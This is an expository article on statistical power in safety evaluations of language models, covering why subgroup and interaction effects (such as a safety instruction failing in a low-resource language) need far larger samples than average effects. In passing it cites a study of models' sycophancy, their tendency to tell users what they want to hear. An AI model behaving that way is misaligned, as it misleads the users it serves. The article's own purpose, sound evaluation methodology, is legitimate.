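# Statistical power for interaction effects and resistant subgroups in safety evaluations of language models

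## Average effects, subgroup effects and the chance of detecting them

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model gives harmful, biased or otherwise unwanted answers to a set of test prompts. Many evaluations also test an intervention, such as adding a safety instruction to the model's input, retraining the model or putting a filter around it, by comparing the rate of unwanted answers with and without the change. They usually report an average over the whole test. An intervention can do well on average and still do nothing for some prompts, such as those in one language or about one kind of harm. Whether an evaluation can reveal such a failure depends largely on its statistical *power*, which is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. An evaluation may have ample power to detect an average effect but very little to detect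 effects within subgroups of prompts.

In an invented example, a developer places an instruction to refuse dangerous requests before every prompt. The model gives harmful answers to 20% of the test prompts without the instruction and 10% with it. One prompt in ten is in a low-resource language, meaning one with little text for training a model.

The *main effect* is the average change an intervention makes across everything tested, which here is a fall of 10 percentage points. A *moderator* is a feature on which the size of an effect may depend. Language, harm category, model and answer format are all possible moderators. An *interaction* is the difference between an intervention's effect at one level of a moderator and its effect at another. A *resistant subgroup* is a set of prompts, languages, models or people in which an intervention has little or no effect, or the opposite of the intended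 effect.

Different subgroup effects can produce the same main effect. The instruction may cut the harmful rate from 20% to 10% in every language, so that the interaction is zero. Or it may do nothing in the low-resource language and cut the rate to 8.9% in all the others. The average rate is still 10%, but the effect is 11.1 points for most users and zero for the rest, so the interaction is 11.1 points.

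### Why 80% power needs an effect of 2.8 standard errors

Any evaluation uses a limited number of prompts, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different result. The *standard error* is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of sampling alone. For a proportion p over n independent prompts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between the proportions in two separate groups of prompts, it is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language model tests, gives both formulas. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts because n is under a square root.

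The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the true effect is zero. Researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below the *significance threshold*, which is 5% by convention. Estimates from repeated samples follow a bell-shaped normal curve around the true effect, and the standard error is the standard deviation of that curve. If the true effect is zero, 5% of estimates fall more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, counting both directions, so an estimate has to be farther from zero than that to count as significant.

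Suppose the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero. Half of all estimates will fall below the significance threshold, so the power is 50%. In a normal curve, 80% of the area lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre, so 80% power requires a true effect of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) starts from the same figure.

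The 80% target is a convention. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a survey of power in language-processing research, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) note that "underpowered" often means less than 80% power. In their example, 65% of a population prefers one dialogue system to another. A sample of 100 people will show a significant preference more than 80% of the time, and a sample of 25 only about 30% of the time.

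For a fixed number of prompts, the rule also gives the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true effect that the design would detect with 80% power. This effect is 2.8 times the standard error.

### The average and the subgroup in the same test

Suppose the developer plans an unpaired comparison, with a separate set of prompts for each condition (each set is an *arm* of the study). Setting the 10-point effect equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for the number of prompts per arm gives

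n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.10² ≈ 196.

About 392 prompts in total are therefore enough to test for the average effect, and usually fewer are needed if the developer runs the same prompts in both arms. However, only about 20 of the 196 prompts in each arm are in the low-resource language. If the instruction works equally well in every language, the developer can expect four harmful answers in that language without the instruction and two with it. The table gives the corresponding figures for each group under the same assumption.

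| | All prompts | Other languages | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per arm | 196 | 176 | 20 |
| Expected harmful answers, without and with the instruction | 39 and 20 | 35 and 18 | 4 and 2 |
| Standard error of the effect | 3.6 points | 3.8 points | 11.2 points |
| True effect in standard errors | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Power | 80% | 76% | 14% |
| Minimum detectable effect | 10 points | 11 points | 31 points |

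The 14% estimate is optimistic, because the normal approximation is rough for groups of 20. Fisher's exact test, which works directly from the counts, has a power of about 7% here. A stronger instruction would not help much, because the minimum detectable effect of 31 points is larger than the model's starting rate of 20% harmful answers. Even an instruction that removed every harmful answer in the language would produce a significant result only about 61% of the time under the normal approximation.

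The developer will therefore probably see a non-significant result in the low-resource language whether or not the instruction works there. The probability of that result is about 86% if the instruction works fully and 95% if it does nothing. Because these probabilities are so close, the result is very weak evidence of resistance. Someone who gave resistance a 50% chance beforehand should raise that to about 53%.

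*Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 psychology articles and estimates that between 76% and 85% of articles discussing a non-significant finding treated it as a sign of no effect. A confidence interval makes this mistake harder because it shows the range of true effects that the data do not rule out at the chosen threshold. If the model gives four harmful answers out of 20 in both arms, the estimated effect is zero, which looks like complete resistance. But the 95% interval runs from a fall of 25 percentage points in harmful answers to a rise of 25, which easily includes the full 10-point benefit.

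To argue that an effect is absent or negligible, a researcher needs a different method. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends *equivalence tests*, among others. An equivalence test checks whether an effect is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, for example 3 points. With 20 prompts per arm, it would almost never succeed because the sample is too small to rule out larger effects.

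To be statistically significant, the estimated fall in the subgroup has to be about 22 points, more than twice the true effect. The few evaluations that detected the effect would therefore exaggerate it, which Card and colleagues describe as typical of underpowered experiments.

### An effect inside a subgroup, or a difference between subgroups

It is easy to confuse whether the instruction reduces harmful answers in the low-resource language with whether it works less well there than in the other languages. The comparison of 20 prompts with 20 addresses the first question, though weakly. To answer the second, the developer has to subtract one effect from the other and test the difference, called the interaction, against its own standard error, which takes even more data. The answers can differ because an instruction may help in every language but help some users much less than others.

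For clinical trials, the guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* emphasizes whether subgroup effects differ from each other, and advises against judging a subgroup by whether its own result is significant. It recommends reporting the estimated difference with a confidence interval, and warns that tests of interaction typically have low power. A non-significant interaction therefore doesn't prove that an intervention works equally well in every subgroup. In *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001) advise caution when subgroups apparently don't differ, unless the researchers planned the study's power with interactions in mind.

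Testing each group separately and finding a significant effect in only one does not show that the intervention works only in that group, though this inference is common. The non-significant result does not show that the effect is absent in the other group, and neither test compares the two effects. Gelman (2005), in *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, gives the example of two experiments with estimated effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The larger estimate is clearly significant and the smaller one is not, but their difference is 15 with a standard error of 14.1, so it is only about 1.1 standard errors from zero. The problem also arises when the p-values are not close to the threshold. Gelman's later post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) makes the same point with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which most readers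 would take for a failure and a clear success.

Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups*, calculated how often the shortcut of testing each group separately misleads when two groups have identical true effects. If each test has power P, the chance that exactly one is significant is 2P(1 − P). This chance reaches 50% when P is one half, although a valid test would report a difference between the groups only 5% of the time. In 10,000 simulated trials with 75% power per group, 37% had exactly one significant result.

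The problem is worse when subgroups differ in size. In the invented example, the separate test has a power of 76% in the other languages and 14% in the low-resource one. Even if the instruction works equally well in both groups, there is a 0.76 × 0.86, or about 65%, chance that the result will be significant in the large group but not in the small one. In that case, an evaluator who relies on the shortcut would wrongly report that the low-resource language is resistant.

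The conclusion may still be true. Bland and Altman reanalysed a study of anxiety before surgery that had used a separate test for each group, and comparing the groups directly did show a difference, though the separate tests could not have established it.

The practice is widespread in fields with long statistical traditions. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles and found that 79 used the shortcut and 78 tested the difference properly. Olivier, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, examined 200 articles whose titles claimed a sex- or gender-dependent effect. Only 48 supported the claim with a suitable test, while 111 tested males and females separately and treated a mismatch in significance as evidence of a difference. The statistics blog Data Colada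 lists this reasoning as one reason so many small studies of interactions seem to succeed.

Testing many subgroups also raises the risk of a false alarm. If an instruction works equally well in ten languages and an evaluator runs ten independent tests at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A *multiple-testing correction* compensates by applying a stricter threshold, which further reduces power.

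### What counts as the sample size

The calculation above assumed 196 independent prompts per arm, with one answer to each from a single model. An evaluator can sample prompts, repeated answers to a prompt, models, or human participants. Which of these counts as the sample size depends on the claim being tested.

Most safety claims are about a kind of request, and the test prompts are a sample of that kind. The US standards agency NIST, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of the wider accuracy are more uncertain, so a difference between two models may be statistically significant for the benchmark but not for the wider universe. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie and colleagues, 2017) shows more generally that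 two different standard errors from the same data can both be correct, because they apply to different target quantities.

Repeated answers are easy to collect, but they add less information than answers to new prompts because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. If the developer ran each of the 20 low-resource prompts ten times, it would have 200 answers per arm, enough for 80% power if they were independent. The usual correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.5, the 200 answers are equivalent to about 36 independent ones, and no amount of repetition would bring that figure above 40. Repetition does reduce the randomness in the model's answers to a given prompt. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum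 detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Most of the remaining variation is between questions, and only adding questions can reduce its effect.

Published results do not always make the unit clear. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic reported a harmful result on four of 328 prompts but had sampled five answers to each, 1,640 in all. The published data are enough to estimate the rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per answer, which matters more to users. Kaur adds that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. The number of units can be much smaller than the number of rows of data. For one measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 670 rows reduce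 to 52 distinct units.

A claim about language models in general needs a sample of models. A model with fixed weights is a single system, as *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) points out, so collecting more answers from it does not enlarge that sample. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, had 1,200 answers per arm for its pooled comparison but only six models for a correlation across models. The correlation was −0.16, with an interval from −0.85 to +0.70, and the paper rightly called it inconclusive. It estimated that detecting even a correlation of 0.50 would take about 29 models. Small panels can also raise the rate of false positives. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, tests on panels of 11 to 20 models that nominally allow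 5% false positives may produce 8% to 12%.

When a claim concerns people, such as whether a chatbot's manner changes how much users trust it, the participants are the sample, and answers from one model cannot replace them. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating repeated answers as independent participants inflates the effective sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. *Mind the Style* (2026), a study of chatbots' communication style, calculated that 80% power would require about 64 people per condition to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, and 170 to 180 to detect a difference of 0.3. The study recruited 470 people across three conditions. Its power calculation covered correlations and differences between conditions, while the analysis of whether gender moderated the effect was exploratory.

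## Why an interaction can need sixteen times the sample

Researchers usually choose a sample size to detect the average effect and look for differences between groups afterwards. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman uses an exam question to work out the consequences. In the question, a study has 80% power to detect the main effect of a treatment. Half of the participants are men and half are women, and the interaction between treatment and sex is half as large as the main effect. Students had to find the study's power to detect the interaction, how many of 1,000 such studies would report a significant interaction, and how much those studies would overestimate its size.

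### Deriving the factors of 4 and 16

Suppose the study has N participants, and half of the men and half of the women receive the treatment. Assume that outcomes have the same standard deviation, σ, within every group. The average of n outcomes has a variance (a squared standard error) of σ²/n, and the variance of the difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances.

The main effect is the difference between the averages of N/2 treated and N/2 untreated participants:

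variance = σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N, so the standard error is 2σ/√N.

The interaction is the effect in men minus the effect in women. It involves four averages, each over N/4 participants:

variance = 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N, so the standard error is 4σ/√N.

The variance of the interaction estimate is four times that of the main effect estimate because it involves twice as many averages, each covering half as many people. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect therefore takes four times the sample. If the interaction is also half as large, its standard error has to be half as large for the same power, which takes another factor of four, or sixteen times the sample in total.

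If a study has 80% power to detect the main effect, that effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. The interaction is half as large and its standard error is twice as large, so it is only 0.7 standard errors from zero. Its estimate has a 10.4% chance of exceeding the significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors, and a 0.4% chance of being significant with the wrong sign. The power is therefore about 11%. Gelman counts only results with the correct sign and gives 10%.

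A significant estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The true interaction is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, so any significant estimate is at least 2.8 times the true size. Significant estimates with the correct sign are, on average, about 3.5 times the true size. If an intervention lowers the rate of harmful answers by 10 percentage points on average, and by 5 points more in one half of the data than in the other, this study can report a significant interaction only if it happens to observe a difference of 14 points or more.

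Researchers who took the exaggerated published estimate of 14 points as the true interaction would plan a new study with a sample about eight times too small. For this reason, Baranger warns in *Interaction analyses* against planning a study from a pilot's estimate.

### When the factor is 16, 4 or 1

The factor of 16 depends on the assumption that the interaction is half the main effect. Gelman described this assumption as a starting point for cases where a treatment works similarly for everyone, with some variation. A later post explaining *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* works through other cases. In the table, the main effect is always 20 and the two groups are equal in size. The last column gives the power for the interaction in a study with 80% power for the main effect.

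| Effect in each half of the data | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the main effect | Power for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 15 | 10 | 16 times | 11% |
| 30 and 10 | 20 | 4 times | 29% |
| 40 and 0 | 40 | the same | 80% |

In the last row, the treatment has no effect on half of the participants, and the study can detect the difference between the two halves as easily as the average effect. In such a case, Gelman would report the two effects separately instead of an average.

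In a safety evaluation, a fully resistant subgroup belongs in the last row. If an instruction failed completely in half of the test prompts, an evaluation of ordinary size would probably reveal the difference. The factor of 16 applies to milder differences, where the instruction works on all the prompts but somewhat less well on some of them. However, resistant subgroups are often much smaller than half of the data, which increases the required sample size again.

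### Subgroups that are a small share of the data

Suppose the subgroup is a share q of the data, and each group still has equal numbers with and without the intervention. The effect inside the subgroup rests on qN observations instead of N, so its variance is 4σ²/(qN). This is 1/q times the variance of the main effect. The effect in everyone else has a variance of 4σ²/((1 − q)N). The interaction is the difference between the two effects, so its variance is the sum:

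4σ²/N × (1/q + 1/(1 − q)) = 4σ²/N × 1/(q(1 − q)).

The multiplier 1/(q(1 − q)) has its lowest value, 4, when the subgroup is half of the data, as in Gelman's case. It rises to 5.3 for a quarter of the data, 11 for a tenth, 21 for a twentieth and 101 for a hundredth. For small subgroups it is close to 1/q, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the subgroup.

The required sample also depends on the size of the interaction. If an intervention has an effect d outside the subgroup and none inside it, the main effect is (1 − q)d and the interaction is d. Detecting the interaction then requires (1 − q)/q times the sample required to detect the main effect. This ratio is 1 for a subgroup that is half of the data, 9 for a tenth and 99 for a hundredth.

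Real datasets can fall far short of such numbers. *KAISEN* (2026), a fairness audit of models that predict clinical risk, looked for gaps of 0.05 in a measure that compares error rates between groups of patients. Detecting such a gap is simpler than detecting an interaction with a treatment, but the audit still estimated that it required roughly 8,000 patients per group, and power at that size was 73% in its simulations. None of its 78 groups was that large. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

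### How many prompts the safety instruction needs

In the invented example of the safety instruction, 392 prompts gave 80% power to detect a fall in harmful answers from 20% to 10%. Suppose that the instruction has this effect in most languages but does nothing in the low-resource language, which supplies a tenth of the prompts. The interaction is then 10 points. With n prompts per arm, 0.1n are in the low-resource language and 0.9n are in the others, so the variance of the interaction is

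(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80)/(0.1n) + (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90)/(0.9n) = 3.20/n + 0.28/n = 3.48/n.

For 80% power, the interaction has to equal 2.8 standard errors:

n = 2.8² × 3.48 / 0.10² ≈ 2,730 per arm, or about 5,500 prompts in total.

This is 14 times the original 392 prompts. The multiple is higher than 11 because the harmful rate in the resistant language stays at 20%, and answers vary more at that rate than at 10%. If the instruction lowered the rate elsewhere to 8.9%, so that the overall rate was still 10%, the interaction would be 11.1 points and about 4,400 prompts would be enough.

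If the instruction works half as well in the low-resource language, it lowers the harmful rate there from 20% to 15%, and the interaction is 5 points. The variance hardly changes:

(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85)/(0.1n) + 0.28/n = 2.88/n + 0.28/n ≈ 3.15/n.

But the squared interaction is now a quarter as large, so each arm needs n = 2.8² × 3.15 / 0.05² ≈ 9,900 prompts, or about 20,000 in total.

The original 392 prompts give about 12% power to detect the interaction if the instruction does nothing in the low-resource language, and about 7% if it works half as well there as in the other languages. The standard error of the interaction is about 13 points, so only an estimate of 26 points or more would be significant. The instruction lowers the rate of harmful answers by about 10 points in the other languages, so to reach significance it would have to appear to *raise* the rate by about 16 points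 in the low-resource one. A significant result from an evaluation of this size would probably make an ineffective instruction look harmful.

The developer can reduce the total by oversampling, which means drawing more prompts from the subgroup than its natural share. If half of the prompts are in the low-resource language, the variance for a completely ineffective instruction is

0.32/(0.5n) + 0.25/(0.5n) = 1.14/n,

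and n = 2.8² × 1.14 / 0.10² ≈ 890 per arm, or about 1,800 in total. The best possible share is about 53%, but it saves almost nothing compared with an even split.

| Effect in the low-resource language | Share of prompts in that language | Total prompts | Prompts in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5,500 | 550 |
| None | 50% | 1,800 | 890 |
| Half as large | 10% | 20,000 | 2,000 |
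| Half as large | 50% | 6,700 | 3,400 |

In the first case, oversampling saves about 3,700 prompts overall but, as the last column shows, takes about 350 more in the low-resource language. If those prompts need a human translator and the others are free, the developer may do better to keep the natural share and run more prompts in the other languages. Even with unlimited prompts in the other languages, the developer would still need about 500 in the low-resource language, because the estimate of the effect in that language has to be precise enough by itself.

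Oversampling also changes the average effect. When half of the prompts are in the resistant language, the unweighted average is 5 points, compared with 9 at the languages' natural shares. The developer therefore has to weight the two languages by their natural shares when reporting the overall effect. The weighted estimate is less precise than one from a natural sample of the same size, but with 1,800 prompts its standard error is still only about 2 points.

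These figures assume separate prompts in each arm. In a paired design, the developer runs every prompt with and without the instruction and compares the two answers. If the correlation between the paired answers is 0.5, about 1,370 prompts, each run twice, can replace the 5,500. Pairing reduces the sample needed for the main effect in the same way, so the interaction still needs a much larger sample.

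### Evidence from psychology

Psychologists often show an effect in one study and then show in a second that some condition makes it disappear. Uri Simonsohn calculated on Data Colada that the second study needs at least twice as many participants per cell as the first, where a cell is one combination of conditions. If the first study had 80% power and the second used the same number per cell, the second would have only 51% power. The second study also has four cells instead of two, so it needs at least four times as many participants in total. If the condition removes only 70% of the effect, it needs eight times as many.

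This agrees with Gelman's table, in which detecting an interaction takes no extra participants if the effect vanishes in half of the data. The two calculations use different baselines. Simonsohn compares the interaction with the full effect found in the first study, which is 40 in the last row of the table, while Gelman compares it with the average over both groups, which is 20 and already takes four times as many participants to detect as an effect of 40. Simonsohn's comparison applies to an evaluator who has measured an intervention in English and wants to know whether it fails in another language. That evaluator should expect to need at least four times the original sample.

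Simonsohn's example is a 1988 experiment by Fritz Strack and colleagues, in which people rated cartoons as funnier when they held a pen in their teeth, which allows a smile, than with their lips. The first study had 31 people per cell. The second tested whether the effect shrank if people held the pen only after seeing the cartoons, so it needed at least 62 per cell, but it had 21. If the first study had 80% power, the second had about 37% by the same arithmetic, even if the effect disappeared completely. Strack and colleagues nevertheless took a non-significant result in the second study as support for their theory.

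Adding a second moderator quadruples the required sample again. If a first study needs 100 people, Simonsohn's rule gives 400 for testing whether a condition removes the effect and 1,600 for testing whether a second condition prevents that removal. An evaluator tests this kind of interaction when asking whether a safety instruction fails in one language only for one category of harm.

*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* (Sommet et al., 2023) sorts interactions into 12 types, according to whether the effect reverses, disappears or shrinks in the second group and how large the effects are within each group. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) gives the sample sizes needed for typical effects in psychology. For 80% power, a study needs 256 participants to detect a reversal, 1,024 to detect a disappearance and 5,575 to detect a partial reduction.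 The formula derived above gives exactly these numbers for interactions of 0.70, 0.35 and 0.15 standard deviations. A complete reversal needs the fewest participants because the two effects have opposite signs, which makes the difference between them twice as large as either one.

Studies are rarely this large. Sommet and colleagues examined 159 studies from recent articles in influential psychology journals and found a median power of 18% to detect an interaction of typical size. They also simulated about 900 million datasets to find ways to gain power without recruiting more people. The largest gain, 75%, came from a mixed design, in which each participant experiences both levels of one factor but only one level of the other. A safety evaluation that runs every prompt with and without an instruction, and compares languages, already uses this design.

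Committing in advance to a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction, gained 21%. Committing in advance to a test for one specific pattern, an effect in one group and none in the other, gained 62%. But the pattern test can also be significant when the effect is the same in both groups, so an evaluator would need a further check before calling a subgroup resistant.

Published interactions have also replicated poorly. Schweizer and Köppel discuss an analysis by Altmejd and colleagues of 131 replication attempts in psychology and economics. Only 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. Low power is a likely cause, but researchers who find no main effect may also search through subgroups until something is significant, and many of the interactions they test may have been implausible from the start.

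Low power and implausible hypotheses both raise the share of significant findings that are false, and together they raise it further. Suppose researchers test 100 possible moderators, of which 25 really matter. With 11% power they would detect about 3 of the 25, and at the 5% threshold they would also get about 4 false alarms from the other 75, so more than half of their significant findings would be false. With 80% power they would detect 20, with the same 4 false alarms. Schweizer and Köppel recommend using this kind of calculation to plan studies, but object to what they consider an overly pessimistic view of research on interactions. They point out that a theory that predicts a reversal can justify a modest sample, and that a moderator chosen for good reasons deserves more trust than one added because it happened to be in the data.

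### The objection that interactions are no harder to detect

Some statisticians reject the idea that interactions are inherently difficult to detect. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, argues that they are often as easy to detect as main effects. It simulates an experiment with 40 participants in four equal groups. The regression model includes two factors, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their product, which is the interaction. When all three coefficients are equal, power is about 35% for each main effect and for the interaction.

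The simulation is correct, but its equal coefficients make the interaction, measured as a difference, twice the main effect. In a balanced experiment, this rescaling gives each factor the values −1 and +1. If every coefficient is 1, the first factor has an effect of 4 at one level of the second factor and 0 at the other. Its average effect is therefore 2, and the difference between its effects is 4. This is the case in the last row of Gelman's table, where the main effect and the interaction need the same sample size.

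Gelman ran the same regression with two codings, using 1,000 simulated observations. When the factors take the values −0.5 and +0.5, the standard errors are 0.63 for a main effect and 1.26 for the interaction. When they take the values −1 and +1, both are 0.31. The second coding also halves the main-effect coefficient and divides the interaction coefficient by four, so the ratio of each coefficient to its standard error stays the same, and so does the power. In Baranger's analysis, which uses correlations, an interaction half as large as the main effect requires 4 times the sample, and one a quarter as large requires 16 times. These figures differ from Gelman's only because the two measure interactions differently.

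With 0/1 coding, which is common, the coefficient usually labelled the main effect is the effect in the baseline group. Its standard error is 0.89, compared with 1.26 for the interaction, so the interaction looks only 1.4 times as uncertain. An evaluator who codes English as 0 and reads that coefficient as the average effect of an intervention is reporting the effect in English alone.

*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute to R. A. Fisher and Frank Yates, who developed the theory of factorial experiments, which vary several factors at once, for agricultural research in the 1920s and 1930s. Fisher argued that such experiments measure interactions with the same precision as single effects. Yates defined the interaction as half the difference between the two separate effects, partly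 so that this would be true. This definition halves the interaction's standard error, but it also halves the size of the effect that the experiment has to detect.

The objection is right that no law of statistics makes interactions small or hard to detect. The factor of 16 combines a fact about standard errors with a guess about the size of the interaction, and anyone with good reason to expect a large interaction can plan a much smaller study. But the assumption of equal coefficients is also a guess, and an extreme one, because it means the effect is zero in half of the data. Planning a sample requires an estimate of the effect in each group, and once those estimates are fixed, the required sample size is the same under every coding.

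Changing the coding also does not make an interaction with a small subgroup easier to detect. The Cambridge simulations show that an interaction is harder to detect when the factors vary little. Membership in a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the data (q = 0.1) has a variance, q(1 − q), of only 0.09, compared with 0.25 for an even split. The multiplier for unequal subgroups, 1/(q(1 − q)), is the reciprocal of that variance.

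In the same simulations, errors in measuring the factors reduced power more for interactions than for main effects. This can matter when software labels prompts by language or harm category. If one in five prompts labelled as low-resource is actually in another language, an interaction of 10 points shrinks to about 8, and the required sample grows by more than half.

*The marginality principle revisited* quotes a deeper version of the objection from the statistician Dennis Lindley. In his example, one factor in an experiment has an effect and the other has none. Keeping the ineffective factor and replacing the effective one with a factor that records whether the two original factors were at the same level leaves the data unchanged, but there is now only an interaction and no main effects. John Nelder replied that such a transformation is mathematically valid but may make no practical sense.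 His reply is convincing for safety evaluations, because a developer decides whether to add an instruction, while the language of a prompt comes from the user. The effect is therefore clearly that of the instruction, and the language is the moderator.

### Evidence from medical trials

In *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004) tested the arithmetic by simulating medical trials with 80% power for the overall effect of a treatment. These trials had only 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size, and needed four times as many patients to reach 80%. Both figures match the second row of Gelman's table.

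Brookes and colleagues' longer 2001 account covers continuous measurements, yes-or-no outcomes and survival times. With at least 200 patients in total, all three gave very similar results. When the interaction was twice the overall effect, the test for it was at least as powerful as the test for the overall effect. When it was less than a fifth of the overall effect, the necessary sample was at least 100 times larger. The formula gives exactly 100 at one fifth, since 4/0.2² = 100. The researchers conclude that the commonly used "rule of four" is often too optimistic, because small interactions are much more likely in practice than large ones.

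In simulated trials where the treatment worked equally well for everyone, testing each subgroup separately still suggested a difference between subgroups 7% to 66% of the time, depending on the design.

A table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same progression. For a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the total sample needed is 664 when the interaction is twice the main effect, 2,656 when the two are equal, and 10,624 when the interaction is half the main effect.

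Trials that test two treatments at once often rely on the treatments not interacting. Walwyn and colleagues describe ISIS-2, which assigned 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks to streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither. Assuming that neither drug changed the other's effect let the investigators use every patient to estimate the effect of each drug. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* warns that a trial generally cannot have both this efficiency and enough power to detect interactions, because a trial large enough to detect them loses the efficiency.

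A study needs a much larger sample to compare several groups than to include them. *Statistical simulations show that scientists need not increase overall sample size*, a paper on animal experiments, finds that including both sexes does not by default require a larger total sample. The exception is a treatment with opposite effects in males and females, because the average effect is then close to zero and hard to detect. An evaluator can therefore spread a fixed number of prompts over ten languages with little loss of precision in the estimate of the average effect. More prompts are needed only to support a claim that the effect differs between languages.

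### Percentage points, ratios and odds

Whether an interaction exists can depend on how an evaluator measures the effect. Suppose an instruction lowers the rate of harmful answers from 40% to 20% for prompts about weapons and from 10% to 5% for prompts about fraud. The effects are 20 and 5 percentage points, so the interaction is 15 points. But the instruction halves the rate in both categories, so there is no interaction if the evaluator measures the effect as a ratio.

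The result differs again on a third scale, the odds of a harmful answer, p/(1 − p). Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, measures effects as ratios of odds. The instruction multiplies the odds by 0.38 for weapons and by 0.47 for fraud, so there is a small interaction on this scale. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, analyse power on all three scales.

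The necessary sample size depends heavily on the choice of scale. With equal numbers of prompts in the two categories, detecting the difference in percentage points with 80% power takes about 750 prompts in total. Detecting the difference in odds ratios takes about 24,500, although the four underlying rates are the same. The ratio of the rates is equal in both categories, so there is no difference to detect on that scale, however large the sample.

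Which group looks resistant can depend on the scale. If the instruction lowers the rate of harmful answers from 40% to 25% in one category and from 10% to 4% in another, the first category has the larger fall in percentage points (15 compared with 6) but the smaller proportional fall (38% compared with 60%).

Percentage points are the natural choice for estimating how many harmful answers an intervention prevents. Ratios are more useful for testing whether it works equally well on whatever harmful answers a model would otherwise give. An evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results, since trying all three scales gives three chances to find an interaction.

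The problem arises only when the groups start from different rates. In the safety-instruction example, every language starts at 20%, so all three scales agree on whether there is an interaction. They also agree about complete failures and reversals, because an instruction that leaves the harmful rate unchanged in one language has no effect there on any scale, and one that raises the rate is harmful on every scale.

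## A fairness protocol that limits what small slices may claim

Most of the sample size calculations so far assume separate prompts in each arm and one answer to each prompt. Pairing the prompts and collecting several answers to each make an average effect much easier to measure, but they help less with measuring differences between subgroups. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, set out a fairness protocol that uses paired prompts throughout. Before running any model, they worked out which parts of the data would be too small to support a test.

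### What pairing and repeated answers save

Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts a paired comparison needs:

n = (z(α/2) + z(β))² × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / δ²

- n is the number of independent prompts, each run under both conditions.
- δ is the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect.
- z(α/2) and z(β) depend on the significance threshold and the power. For a 5% threshold and 80% power they add up to the familiar 2.8.
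- σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances between repeated answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, under each condition.
- K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of answers to each prompt under each condition.
- ω² is the variance, from prompt to prompt, of the true difference between the conditions.

If x₁ and x₂ are a prompt's true rates of harmful answers under the two conditions, then ω² = Var(x₁) + Var(x₂) − 2Cov(x₁, x₂). Pairing lowers the variance through the covariance term, because prompts that often produce harmful answers without a safety instruction also tend to do so with it, and subtracting one rate from the other removes this shared difficulty. The formula divides only the σ² terms by K, so sampling more answers per prompt does not change ω², and only adding prompts can reduce its effect.

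Miller's worked example calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 prompts. It uses an ω² of 1/9, but its stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730 prompts. The same correction lowers the minimum detectable effects in the 198-question example quoted earlier from 13.2 and 7.5 points to 12.9 and 6.8.

The table applies the formula to the invented safety instruction, which lowers the harmful rate from 20% to 10%. It assumes that the paired answers have a correlation of 0.5, as before, and that 80% of the variance in single answers lies between prompts.

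| Answers per prompt in each condition | Total prompts, separate sets | Total prompts, same set in both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 392 | 102 |
| 5 | 330 | 71 |
| Unlimited | 314 | 63 |

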